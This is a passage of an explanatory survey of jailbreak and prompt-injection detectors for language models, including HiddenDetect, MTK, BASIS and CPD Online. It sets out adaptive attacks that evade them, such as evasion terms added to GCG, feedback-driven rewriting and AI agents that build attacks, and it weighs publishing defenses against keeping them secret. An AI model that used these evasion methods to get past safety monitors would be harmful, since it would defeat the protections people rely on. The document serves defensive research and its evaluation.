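Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, instead measured how close a model is to refusing. They designed their detector for models that accept images as well as text. At its final layer, a language model converts the hidden state into a score for every token it could produce next. HiddenDetect applies the same conversion at earlier layers and compares the result with a refusal vector r, which has a 1 for each token typical of refusals, such as "sorry" or "cannot," and a 0 for every other token. If hₗ is the list of token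 scores at layer l, the comparison is the cosine similarity

Fₗ = (hₗ · r) / (‖hₗ‖ ‖r‖)

Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens, "sorry," "cannot," "sure" and "the," so that r is (1, 1, 0, 0). Token scores of (3, 1, 0, 0) point toward a refusal and give a similarity of 0.89, while scores of (0, 1, 3, 0) give 0.22.

HiddenDetect's detection statistic is roughly the sum of Fₗ over the range of layers where this similarity best separates a few harmful examples from harmless ones. Its AUROC averaged 0.92, 0.90 and 0.83 on three models, higher than that of seven other methods. Jiang and colleagues also found that the refusal signal was weaker for jailbreaks than for direct requests and peaked at later layers.

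SaP, from 2025, checks whether the hidden state z at one layer lies inside a safe region with flat sides. In two dimensions the region would be a polygon. Each side j has a direction φⱼ and an offset ξⱼ, and the detection statistic is

s(x) = maxⱼ (φⱼ · z − ξⱼ)

A positive score means that z lies beyond at least one side, and SaP then flags the prompt.

GradSafe (2024) uses gradients with respect to the model's parameters rather than its input. It looks for patterns typical of unsafe prompts in the gradients of the parameters that matter most for safety.

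### An attacker with full knowledge

In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested these four detectors and their own, MTK, against an attacker with full access to both the language model and the detector. For each detector, they added an evasion term to GCG, the optimizer that appends a suffix to a harmful request. They based the terms for the earlier detectors on published descriptions. They set thresholds at 5% false positives and ran each detector on 1,000 prompts, half harmless and half jailbreaks aimed at that detector. The table also gives their results for ordinary GCG, which ignores the detector.

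| Detector | True positive rate, ordinary GCG, Llama 2 | True positive rate, adaptive attack, Llama 2 | Joint evasion rate, Llama 2 | Joint evasion rate, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 78% | 90% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 62% | 92% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 48% | 90% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 50% | 81% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 17% | 13% |

The joint evasion rate across the four earlier detectors averaged 60% on Llama 2 and 88% on Vicuna. False positive rates on the test prompts ranged from 3% to 9%, so the thresholds were not unusually lenient.

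Zhang and colleagues estimated the joint evasion rates by multiplying attack success rates by escape rates, which can mislead when success and escape are correlated. On Vicuna, the four earlier detectors flagged none of the adaptive jailbreaks, so every successful attack escaped and the product is exact. On Llama 2, correlation could change the figures, but MTK would still have the lowest rate. If the success and escape rates describe the same prompts, MTK's true joint evasion rate was at most 24%, and each of the others had a rate of at least 39%.

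Comparing the adaptive attack with ordinary GCG helps separate the effect of knowing the detector from weaknesses the detector already had. The clearest evidence that the evasion term mattered comes from HiddenDetect, which caught most ordinary GCG prompts on Llama 2 and had an AUROC of 0.95 against them on Vicuna, but caught almost none of the adaptive prompts on either model. HSF missed most GCG prompts on Llama 2 even when the attack had no evasion term. On Vicuna, HSF, SaP and GradSafe had AUROCs of only about 0.6 against ordinary GCG, where 0.5 is chance, so an attacker there had less to gain from knowing how they worked.

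Some attacks evaded these detectors without an evasion term. Zhang and colleagues also tried ten existing jailbreak methods, including one that Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues published in April 2024. Against that method on Llama 3, HSF had an AUROC of 0.002 and HiddenDetect 0.088. Figures this close to zero mean the detectors gave nearly every jailbreak a lower score than the harmless prompts. HSF appeared in September 2024 and HiddenDetect in February 2025, both after the attack, so their publication can't have led to it.

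Zhang and colleagues say their adaptive attacks succeed because the detectors use only one layer or a fixed set of layers, which lets an attacker move the signs of harm to other layers. The results fit this explanation but don't isolate it as the cause. HiddenDetect combines a range of layers, and on Llama 2 it did worse than HSF, which reads only the last one.

The same paper tested harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a shopkeeper's question about common shoplifting methods. HSF flagged 32% of these prompts, compared with 9% for GradSafe, 6% for HiddenDetect, 3% for SaP and 2% for MTK. Adding similar prompts, labeled harmless, to HSF's training data reduced its false positive rate to 27% but lowered its true positive rate on ordinary GCG from 38% to 23%.

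### Ranking neighbors layer by layer

Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK) compares each prompt with 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts. At every layer, it ranks the reference prompts by the distance between their hidden states and the new prompt's, then records the ranks of the nearest harmless prompts.

Suppose the reference collection contains three harmless prompts and three harmful ones. At an early layer, all three harmful prompts are closer to the new prompt than any harmless one, so the nearest harmless prompt ranks fourth. At a middle layer, only one harmful prompt is closer, so the nearest harmless prompt ranks second. At a late layer, the nearest harmless prompt ranks first. MTK's record for the new prompt is 4, 2, 1, while a typical harmless prompt might produce 1, 1, 1. The real detector averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless prompts, which makes the record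 less sensitive to a single unusual neighbor.

Zhang and colleagues found that jailbreaks tended to resemble harmful requests at the early and middle layers and harmless ones at deeper layers. MTK learns what the records of harmless prompts look like and flags unusual ones, so it needs no examples of jailbreaks. It uses an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and scores each item by how few splits are needed to separate it from the rest.

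MTK's average AUROC over the ten existing attacks was between 0.92 and 0.95 on each of four models. But a service with many harmless users would probably need a false positive rate well below 5%, and MTK's advantage is less useful at such rates. On ordinary GCG prompts, its true positive rate was 74% at a false positive rate of 1% and 19% at a rate of 0.1%, compared with 52% and 3% for HiddenDetect.

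The adaptive results for MTK are weaker evidence than those for the four earlier detectors. Zhang and colleagues designed MTK, so they had less reason to keep looking for ways around it than around rival detectors. As with the image defenses, their attack on their own detector may have failed only because it was a poor attack.

MTK is also difficult to test with optimized attacks. A small change to a prompt's hidden state usually leaves all the rankings unchanged, so they give the optimizer no measure of progress toward evading the detector. Zhang and colleagues therefore optimized three substitute scores that they expected to make jailbreaks look more like harmless prompts. Poor results from these attacks can't establish that MTK is robust, because Athalye and colleagues had seen image defenses look robust when optimizers lacked a useful measure of progress.

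The details of the test add to the uncertainty. On Llama 2, Zhang and colleagues tried each substitute score with nine weights on evasion. They took MTK's 17% joint evasion rate from the score they considered strongest, at the weight where the most attacks succeeded, but another score reached 19%. They also report that MTK flagged 85% of adaptive prompts on average. That average includes six combinations of score and weight in which MTK flagged every prompt but no attack succeeded, so those six provide little evidence of security.

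The reference and test prompts came partly from the same datasets, which may also have made the task easier. Zhang and colleagues say that they used different datasets for the two, but they list AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, as a source of both reference prompts and the requests behind the jailbreaks. The reference collection also included 200 prompts from OR-Bench, the benchmark of alarming but harmless prompts on which MTK had a false positive rate of 2%. When Zhang and colleagues varied the sources of the reference prompts, MTK's AUROC averaged 0.88 and ranged from 0.82 to 0.93.

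Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attack might invalidate MTK's central assumption, that jailbreaks follow a different path through the layers. All their adaptive tests used the same optimizer, so their results provide little evidence about attackers who search in other ways.

### Attention to instructions and data

In August 2026, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, presented a detector for prompt injection. A language model's layers contain many attention heads, which determine how much each earlier token influences the processing of the current one. Each head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens. BASIS adds up the weight that a head gives to the developer's instructions, S_ins, and to the outside material the model is working on, S_data. It then computes

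ρ = S_ins / (S_ins + S_data)

If a head gives a weight of 0.3 to the instructions, 0.1 to the material and the rest to formatting tokens, its ratio is 0.75. An injection in the material that reverses the first two weights lowers the ratio to 0.25.

BASIS feeds the ratios from all heads into two simple classifiers. One estimates whether the material contains an injection, and the other estimates whether the model will obey it. BASIS blocks the input only if both scores exceed their thresholds. It makes this decision before the model starts to answer.

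The second classifier is there because many injections fail. In one test, the open model Qwen3-8B classified texts as positive or negative. Of 500 injections, 322 failed with the most basic of six instruction templates, and all 500 failed with each of the two most protective ones. Detectors that looked only for the presence of an injection blocked at least 86% of the failed attempts, which also prevented the model from completing the user's task. BASIS blocked at most 12.4% of them, but up to 3.8% of all injections, depending on the template, got past it and succeeded.

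Qin and colleagues also tested attackers who could see both classifiers' scores. An input passes if either score is low enough, so they attacked each classifier separately. They used GCG and AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm that produces readable jailbreaks, with 50 attempts in each of the four conditions.

| Attack | Successful injections | Successful injections that BASIS blocked | Joint evasion rate |
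|---|---|---|---|
| Not adapted to BASIS | 50 of 500 | 94.0% | 0.6% |
| GCG against the classifier for obedience | 45 of 50 | 73.3% | 24.0% |
| AutoDAN against the classifier for obedience | 50 of 50 | 100% | 0% |
| GCG against the classifier for presence | 50 of 50 | 100% | 0% |
| AutoDAN against the classifier for presence | 49 of 50 | 100% | 0% |

These joint evasion rates come from direct counts, so they don't depend on an assumption about correlation. In the worst case, 12 of 50 attempts both controlled the model and escaped detection. With so few attempts, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 37%, and even the conditions with no evasions could have an underlying rate of several percent.

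In the worst case, the adaptive attack raised the share of injections that succeeded from 10% to 90% and the share of successful injections that BASIS missed from 6% to 27%. The test covered one model, one task and one instruction template. Qin and colleagues conclude that BASIS still offers meaningful protection but that adaptive attacks can weaken it.

In both studies, defense designers with full access to the detectors wrote the evasion terms to measure robustness. The results show that a published description can be enough to build an evasion term, and that the term made a large difference for HiddenDetect. They are not evidence that anyone attacking a system in use has built one.

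### A running sum of token entropy

Token entropy requires less access to a model than these detectors do. It needs only the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens that could come next. If token v has probability p(v) at position t, the entropy is

Hₜ = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

Entropy near zero means that the model is almost certain of its prediction, as in STRIP's test for backdoor triggers. Entropy depends only on how uncertain the model was before reading the next token, while perplexity depends on how unlikely that token was. A text can therefore keep the model uncertain throughout even if each of its tokens is reasonably likely.

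In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) observe that suffixes from attack optimizers often raise token entropy and keep it high. They suggest that high-entropy positions suit an optimizer because more tokens fit the text there. Their detector, CPD Online, looks for the point in a prompt where such a rise begins.

The detector first needs to know what level of entropy is normal. It takes this from the system prompt, the fixed instructions that a developer places before every user's message. If μ is the median entropy over the system prompt and σ measures the typical distance from that median, the detector standardizes each token in the user's message as

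Zₜ = (Hₜ − μ) / σ

For example, if μ is 2 and σ is 1, an entropy of 3.1 becomes 1.1. Using medians keeps a few unusual tokens in the system prompt from distorting the baseline.

CPD Online then adds up the standardized values, resetting the total to zero whenever it would become negative:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ − k)

The constant k, called the slack, keeps small increases from accumulating. E. S. Page introduced this kind of running sum in 1954. The detection statistic for a whole prompt is the highest value Wₜ reaches.

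If the slack is zero and the first five standardized values are 0.2, −0.5, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.4, the running sums are 0.2, 0, 1.1, 2.0 and 3.4. A threshold of 3 therefore triggers an alarm at the fifth token, even though no single value comes close to 3. The sum was last zero at the second token, so the detector estimates that the suffix began at the third. With a slack of 0.5, the sums would be 0, 0, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.9, too low to trigger an alarm.

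### How CPD Online compared with perplexity

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested CPD Online on six open models, with 1,012 attack prompts from five optimizers and 1,012 harmless prompts for each model. The optimizers included GCG, both AutoDAN attacks, BEAST and AdvPrompter. They measured performance with F1, which combines the true positive rate R with P, the share of flagged prompts that really are attacks:

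F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

CPD Online had an F1 of 0.82 on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, compared with 0.74 for the best windowed perplexity filter, which scores short stretches of text separately. Flagging every prompt would have given an F1 of 0.67, because half the prompts were attacks. CPD Online also had the highest F1 on the other five models, but on the smaller Vicuna model its lead was only 0.001 and its AUROC was lower than the windowed filter's.

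Whole-prompt perplexity had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.51, close to chance, because Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose harmless prompts to match the perplexities of the fluent attacks. The result therefore doesn't show how a perplexity filter would perform on ordinary traffic. The matching let them test whether other signals can still separate attacks from harmless prompts when perplexity can't.

The running sum contributed more than the choice of entropy. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tried token entropy and the negative log probability of each actual token (the quantity that perplexity averages), both as running sums and one token at a time.

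| Method on Llama 2 | F1 with token entropy | F1 with negative log probability |
|---|---|---|
| Running sum | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Highest single token | 0.70 | 0.73 |

Adding up the values improved F1 by 0.12 for entropy and 0.14 for log probability. The best combination used the perplexity signal rather than entropy, so the way earlier perplexity filters combined the values may explain much of their weakness against these attacks. Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept entropy for their main detector because it let them use the system prompt as a baseline.

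The running sum also located suffixes more accurately. Of the Llama 2 prompts that triggered CPD Online, 80% were attacks where the alarm began inside the suffix, and the other 20% were harmless. With windowed perplexity, 17% to 46% of alarms were confined to the suffix, depending on the window's length. An operator could use the location to remove or inspect part of a message instead of rejecting all of it.

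At the threshold with the best F1, CPD Online would still cause too many false alarms to block prompts on its own. In a smaller test on Llama 2, it flagged 84% of attacks and 29% of harmless prompts at that threshold, while the windowed filter flagged 82% of attacks and 37% of harmless prompts. Jain and colleagues considered a false alarm rate of about one in ten unacceptable for a perplexity filter.

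Alshaalan and Rodrigues therefore also tried CPD Online as a first check that decides which prompts to send to Llama Guard, a language model trained to recognize unsafe content. On a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4% of them attacks, this avoided 42% of the calls to the first version of Llama Guard. The combined system caught 82% of attacks, compared with 85% for Llama Guard alone, and a slightly larger share of its alarms were correct. The combined system misses any attack that the first check lets through, because Llama Guard never receives it.

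CPD Online's advantage over perplexity disappeared when Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested it on a kind of attack they had not used to set the threshold. With zero slack, its average F1 was between 0.45 and 0.49 in three versions of this test, and the best windowed filter's was 0.01 to 0.02 higher. Both scores were low partly because each test contained far fewer attacks than harmless prompts. The two methods' AUROCs remained similar. So CPD Online's lead in the main test depended partly on setting the threshold with examples of the attacks in the test.

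Some of the GCG suffixes in the main test included an evasion term for Llama Guard, but neither the main evaluation nor the appendices report an attack optimized against CPD Online. The results apply to attackers who don't know about the detector, so they can't be compared directly with the adaptive results for MTK or BASIS. Alshaalan and Rodrigues recommend using CPD Online as a first-stage signal alongside other classifiers and regularly checking its false alarms in different languages.

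A later defense, *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026), also uses entropy, a baseline and accumulation over time, but it acts on the model's answer instead of classifying the prompt. TERM measures attention entropy, which is higher when attention heads spread their weight over more tokens, and compares its level during the answer with its level while the model read the prompt. If an increase persists, TERM weakens or reverses the changes that one layer makes to the hidden states.

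On Llama 3.1, TERM raised the share of jailbreaks that failed from 38% to 97%, averaged over seven attacks. With TERM, the model refused 1.4% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Removing the baseline raised this to 78%, and removing accumulation raised it to 83%, so both were necessary to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Dang and colleagues cite CPD Online but don't test it, and they leave adaptive attacks on TERM to future work.

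## What an attacker gains from knowing the defense

The designers who tested MTK and BASIS gave their simulated attackers full access to the detector. Such an attacker knows how the defense works, gets feedback on every attempt, and can keep searching until the computing budget runs out. Publishing a detector mainly gives attackers knowledge of how it works, although open code also lets them run private tests. To measure how much this knowledge helps, an experiment must vary only what the attacker knows and hold feedback and computing power fixed, which few experiments do.

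### Twelve defenses and one direct comparison

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The defenses included extra instructions to the model, models trained on examples of attacks, filters that scan text for injections, and tests built around a secret. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

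The original evaluations relied mostly on fixed collections of old attacks or on general-purpose optimizers. For most of the prompt injection defenses, Nasr and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite an injection after seeing how the defended system responded to earlier versions. They allowed up to 800 queries in each of 80 scenarios, in which an AI agent uses tools such as email and a calendar. An injection counted as a success only if the agent carried it out with the defense running, so these success rates are joint evasion rates.

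Knowing the defense sometimes helped attackers very little. Against defenses that only add instructions to the prompt, the attacks that worked were of the same kinds that worked with no defense.

The most direct measurement is of MELON, a defense that runs the agent twice, once with the user's real request and once with a harmless substitute. If the agent takes the same action both times, the action probably came from an instruction hidden in the material the agent read, and MELON raises an alarm. It works best if attackers don't know the substitute request. The table gives the results for an agent based on the open model Llama 3.3.

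| Attack on MELON | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Fixed, standard injection | 23% |
| Search without knowledge of MELON | 76% |
| Search with MELON's paper and code | 95% |

Searching with feedback raised the attack's success rate by 53 percentage points, to 76%. Knowing the defense then raised it another 19 points, to 95%, eliminating about four fifths of the remaining failures. Nasr and colleagues did not report results for a fixed injection written by someone who had read the MELON paper, which would have shown how much knowing the defense helps without feedback.

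The 19-point difference is only about 15 of the 80 scenarios. If the two results are treated as independent samples, the real gain could plausibly be from 8 to 30 points. The comparison also covers a single model, and Nasr and colleagues note that results vary a good deal between runs of the search. Their informed attacker had both the paper and the code, so the result doesn't show how much protection an operator would regain by writing a private substitute request.

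An attack on Data Sentinel suggests that knowing how a defense works can be of little use without feedback on attempts to evade it. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats failure to repeat the key as a sign of injection. The attacking model had the method section of the Data Sentinel paper from the start, yet its first attempts failed. It improved abruptly after a few attempts had partly worked, and eventually evaded the defense in every case.

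Model Armor, a proprietary Google filter, failed in about 90% of the scenarios on one model when Nasr and colleagues fed its scores back to their attack search. Three filters with public designs failed in 71% to 94% of scenarios on the same model, so keeping Model Armor's design private gave no clear advantage. Attackers could learn from the scores instead of the design, as with Cylance's antivirus product. Nasr and colleagues did not repeat the test with the scores hidden, which would have shown how much the scores helped.

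Two of the public filters were strict enough to reduce the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%, so leniency does not explain why the filters failed. A company would probably have to loosen them before using them, which would make evasion easier.

### What the contest participants knew

Nasr and colleagues held an online contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants did not know that some challenges included a defense, and the organizers hid the models' names. But participants had unusually good feedback, because they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions live. They could also see the user's task and the action they had to make the agent take. Together they solved every challenge.

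MELON did make the attackers' work harder. On one model, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defense and 0.4% with MELON. But with a filter called PromptGuard, the success rate was higher than without it on five of six models, probably because the two versions of the challenge attracted people with different skills or persistence rather than because the filter helped them. The contest also tested each defense on only one task.

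In 29 scenarios, the participants and the automated search attacked the same defended system. In each scenario, at least one participant succeeded, and the search succeeded in 69% of them. The participants' result combines many people's attempts, while the search ran once per scenario. Of the three individuals who attempted all 29, one succeeded in 75%, more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

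The contest shows that a large group with good feedback can defeat a defense without knowing about it. It had no comparison group of participants who knew the defenses, so it can't show how many attempts that knowledge would have saved. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give details of their defenses to the people they hire to test their systems.

### Attacks tailored to a particular defense

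Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, defeated eight defenses, with success rates above 50% against each. For two of the eight, they also tried strings optimized against an agent with no defense. An optimizer also produced the strings tailored to those two defenses, so comparing the two sets gives a better idea of the value of tailoring than a comparison with handwritten attacks would. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) used the same kind of untailored attack for its first tests of defenses.

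| Defense | Agent's model | Untailored attack | Tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Vicuna | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filter | Llama 3 | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing | Llama 3 | 8% | 54% |

Tailoring the strings to the defense added 26 to 52 points, more than knowing the defense added against MELON. The perplexity filter flagged 65% of untailored strings but only 1% of tailored ones. Zhan and colleagues also tried each set of tailored strings against the other defenses, and in most cases the strings worked best against the defense they were made for.

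These gains probably overstate what an attacker would get from reading a paper. The tailored attacks were built with full access to the parameters of both the agent and the defense, and the one aimed at the perplexity filter also used a different optimizer, Zhu and colleagues' AutoDAN. The study used 100 test cases and two fairly small models, tested one defense at a time, and did not measure false positives.

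A more recent benchmark covers AI agents that browse the web. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, placed deceptive pop-ups on copies of real websites. One attacker used a fixed pop-up and knew nothing about the defense, while the other had a description of the defense and up to ten rounds of feedback.

Knowing the defense helped the attacker most against SnapGuard, a detector that combines statistics computed from a screenshot with a search for certain phrases. The attack's success rate rose from 16% to 81% on agents that also read a page's code, and from 24% to 78% on agents that see only the screenshot. In 16 of the 21 combinations of defense and agent, however, the fixed pop-up already succeeded at least 87% of the time, so knowing the defense could help little.

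The SnapGuard result follows the pattern of earlier detectors with published statistics, but it can't show which of the attacker's advantages mattered. The informed attacker had a description of the detector and also received its measured values after each round. In the main tests, the same small model was both agent and attacker, but the finished pop-ups also worked on agents built on two other models, much as altered images often transfer between classifiers.

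In *The Model Knows Better* (2026), attackers appeared to gain more from feedback than from knowing the defense. The paper tests a defense for medical systems in which several models work together. Three fixed attacks, each written to defeat a different step of the defense, succeeded in 3% to 14% of cases. An attacker who did not know about the defense, but could rewrite an attack up to five times after seeing the system's answer, succeeded in 27% to 35%. The comparison is uneven, because the rewritten attacks were also stronger with no defense in place (54% to 84%, compared with 19% to 52% for the fixed attacks) and needed to work only once in several tries.

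A complete experiment would test attackers who have only knowledge of the defense, only feedback, both, or neither. *RATION* (2026), which proposes a way to control what AI agents are allowed to do, comes closer to this than most. It tests a fixed attack designed with the defense in mind separately from two attacks that use feedback over up to 200 runs per task. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which describes a defense that rewrites prompts, distinguishes attackers who are unaware of the defense, those who know that one exists, and those who know its exact rule. But it tests only unaware attackers, and it doesn't claim that the defense withstands those who know the rule.

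### Feedback and repeated attempts

Jain, Hartmann and Li's benchmark *Adaptive Adversaries*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, varied only the number of attempts. A language model attacked other models in 21 scenarios, adjusting its approach after each response. The share of attacks that had succeeded rose from between 0% and 1% on the first turn to between 8.3% and 19.0% after 15 rounds.

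This increase doesn't necessarily show that the attackers learned from feedback. With an independent 1% chance of success per attempt, 15 attempts would produce at least one success 14% of the time. Success rates of 0.6% to 1.4% per attempt would produce the whole reported range. Separating learning from repetition would require comparing these attackers with others who made 15 attempts without seeing the responses.

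The defending models had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not detect that an attacker was trying repeatedly. Their weaknesses differed. In one scenario, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 7% for each of the other two models, although its overall attack success rate was the lowest or close to it. With only 21 scenarios, a different selection could change the ranking. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone.

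Short tests can miss weaknesses that take longer to find. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran black-box attacks for 500 rounds. The strongest defenses that relied on the model's own behavior held for 247 to 277 rounds and then failed almost completely, so a test of 200 rounds would have made them look secure. A filter on the model's output leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This is good evidence that the filter resists attackers who learn only from the system's responses, but the test didn't cover attackers who know the filter's rules.

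A capable attacking model may also need less information in advance. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that a ready-made database of attack strategies helped a weaker attacking model more than a stronger one. The database contained general strategies, and the paper did not test whether descriptions of particular defenses work the same way. If they do, publishing a defense will help the most capable attackers least.

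### The price of evasion

Making an attack harder to detect can also make it less effective. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, measured both effects on 91 prompt injections. A language model rewrote each injection as ordinary-looking text, and Biswas kept the version that a detector scored lowest. The rewriter could query the detector but had no access to its internals. Biswas then tested whether the selected versions still worked on a small open model.

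The table shows results for two publicly released detectors. Each estimated rate for the original injections is the product of separate rates in the study.

| Measure | Prompt-Guard-2 | ProtectAI-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original injections that escaped detection | 59.3% | 64.8% |
| Rewritten injections that escaped detection | 98.9% | 86.8% |
| Success of originals on the target model | 38.5% | 38.5% |
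| Success of rewritten versions on the target model | 15.4% | 19.8% |
| Joint evasion rate of originals, estimated | 22.8% | 24.9% |
| Joint evasion rate of rewritten versions, counted | 15.4% | 16.5% |

Rewriting got almost every injection past Prompt-Guard-2, but the success rate on the target model fell from 0.385 to 0.154. For ProtectAI-v2, it fell to 0.198. If escaping detection and succeeding are uncorrelated, the attacker would probably have done better to leave the injections alone, because the detectors already missed most of them. That assumption is plausible, since in a larger test by Biswas, the injections that these two detectors missed succeeded about as often as those they caught.

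The sample is too small to be sure that rewriting was counterproductive. The 95% intervals for the counted joint evasion rates are about 9% to 23% for Prompt-Guard-2 and 9% to 24% for ProtectAI-v2. Biswas considers the counted rates a lower limit on what attackers could achieve, because the study used a single rewriter with few attempts. The study also selected rewrites by the detector's score alone, which amounts to using an evasion term without a term for the attacker's goal.

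Evading the defense reduced attack success less in the experiments by Nasr and colleagues, whose search aimed both to evade the defense and to make the attack work. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search's success rate fell from 100% with no defense to 89% with MELON and 71% with PIGuard, the most resistant of the filters. The median number of queries before the first success rose from 13 with no defense to 20 with MELON and 46 with PIGuard, still few for an automated program.

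### AI agents that build the attack

Researchers took one to two months to evade the first perplexity filters and five months to evade the odds test. If an AI agent could read a new paper and build an attack on its defense, the delay might shrink to days. Carlini and colleagues designed AutoAdvExBench to measure how well agents can do this against defended image classifiers. An agent can receive the paper describing a defense, its code and 1,000 images, and must alter the images so that the defended classifier gets them wrong.

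The benchmark contains 51 defenses in their original research code and 24 in simplified versions written as exercises. A defense counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half the normal level. In March 2025, the best agent broke 11 of the 51 (21%), while an agent using a different model broke 18 of the 24 exercises (75%). Attacking a defense cost between about $0.50 and $4. An ensemble of newer agents later broke 37% of the research defenses and 87% of the exercises. Those agents also used 2025 models. AI systems have since become much better at long programming tasks, so current agents would probably score higher.

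Giving the early agents the defense's paper did not improve their results and sometimes made them worse. Even a published attack on the same defense did not help significantly. Most agents got stuck before this information could help. The best one got only 31 of the 51 defenses to run in a usable form, and no agent broke any of the 16 that depended on an old version of one software library. The main obstacle was getting research code to work. This suggests that clean, well-documented code would have helped these agents more than a clear explanation of the idea. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that human attackers also learn more from a defense's code than from its paper.

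*Claudini* (2026) had AI agents invent better attack optimizers for language models. The agents could use a library of more than 30 published methods and had a fixed computing budget for each test. Their best methods succeeded up to 80% of the time against one open safety model, compared with less than 50% for existing methods. Against a model hardened against prompt injection, they succeeded 100% of the time, up from 82%.

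The agents developed the methods used against the hardened model by building on published attacks and running automated experiments on other models, with an unrelated task. They did not rely on studying the hardened model's defense, so hiding its design would not have prevented that work, although the finished attacks still needed white-box access to the hardened model. Designers can use the same agents to test a defense before they release it, and *Claudini* argues that automated attack research of this kind should be the minimum standard for such testing.

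## The case for publishing defenses and the case for secrecy

Attackers who know how a defense works often do better against it, as the comparison of attacks on MELON showed. This is a reason to keep designs secret, but publication can also help people find and fix weaknesses, and a secret may not last. One answer, from nineteenth-century cryptography, is to keep only a small, replaceable part of a system secret.

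### What a detector has in place of a key

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) translates the second as saying that the system "must not require secrecy", so that an enemy can steal it without causing trouble. The third says that users must be able to remember the keys and change them easily. Petitcolas explains that every secret is a possible point of failure, so any security system should have few secrets and make them easy to replace.

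A company can follow Kerckhoffs's rule without publishing its detector's design. The rule requires designers to assume that attackers know the design, and a company can do this by testing the detector privately against fully informed attackers.

The mathematician Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), also assumed that the enemy knows the system. He called the assumption pessimistic and therefore safe, but also realistic in the long run, because the owner of a system must expect the enemy to discover it. He defined a cipher as a set of possible ways to transform a message, with a key that selects one of them. A cipher with only one possible key provides no secrecy, because the enemy then knows as much as the intended reader.

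For most published detectors, anyone who has the formula, the fitted parameters and the threshold can compute the same score as the defender. Keeping the parameters and threshold private creates some uncertainty for attackers, but it protects a detector less well than a secret key protects a cipher. A slightly wrong cipher key is normally useless, whereas attackers have evaded detectors by studying an approximate copy. Defenders can also replace a cipher key in moments, but changing a detector's parameters requires retraining, and the retrained detector may have the same weaknesses.

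Secrets can also leak through use. Shannon estimated how much intercepted text an enemy needs to identify the message and key as

N ≈ H(K) / D

where H(K) measures the number of possible keys and D measures how predictable the language is. A simple substitution cipher, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys. Even so, about 30 letters of intercepted English are usually enough to leave only one plausible solution. A detector similarly reveals something about its secrets each time it blocks or passes an input, which is how Anagram's random mask became vulnerable. The number of possible keys therefore matters less than how much each answer reveals and how often the operator changes the key.

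A secret key also helps little if the same input evades the detector under most keys. An attacker whose input evades it under 90% of the possible keys will succeed nine times in ten without knowing which key is in use. Carlini and Wagner defeated the dropout detector in roughly this way. Some detectors, such as monotonic classifiers, provide part of their protection without a key.

### Outside scrutiny

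Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, explain why most computer security researchers favor openness. They accept that hiding a well-designed system can make it harder to attack, because attackers must first work out how it works. But they object to relying on secrecy. It can give a company false confidence, and in their account, decades of experience show that it tends to weaken systems indirectly. A malicious person may also find a flaw that no one has described.

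Openness lets outsiders look for flaws and lets other designers learn from them. Researchers commonly report a flaw to the system's owner first and publish it after a delay, which gives the owner time to fix it. Hall and colleagues do not ask companies to disclose every detail, and they give no single rule for what to reveal and to whom.

Detectors particularly need outside scrutiny because their designers have often overestimated them. If the image detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested had stayed private, outsiders could not have corrected the designers' claims, and a company might have relied on one of the detectors.

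However, publishing a defense doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine it. Hall and colleagues cite security writer Bruce Schneier's warning that open code improves security only if people study it and developers fix bugs promptly. Many published detectors get neither study nor prompt fixes.

Hall and colleagues also acknowledge that much of the security community's case rests on shared experience, with relatively few written records. A controlled comparison would be difficult because nobody can observe what would have happened to an open system if its owner had kept it closed.

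### A model of hackers choosing where to look

*The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) uses game theory to examine one argument for openness, that secrecy lets malicious people learn about flaws before defenders do. In the model, hackers choose between open and closed systems and compete to find a flaw first. Good-faith hackers report the flaw so that the owner can fix it. Malicious hackers exploit or sell it, and usually gain more from finding it than good-faith hackers do.

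If n hackers with skills s₁ to sₙ examine the same system, the chance that hacker i finds the flaw first is

pᵢ = w(sᵢ) / (w(s₁) + … + w(sₙ))

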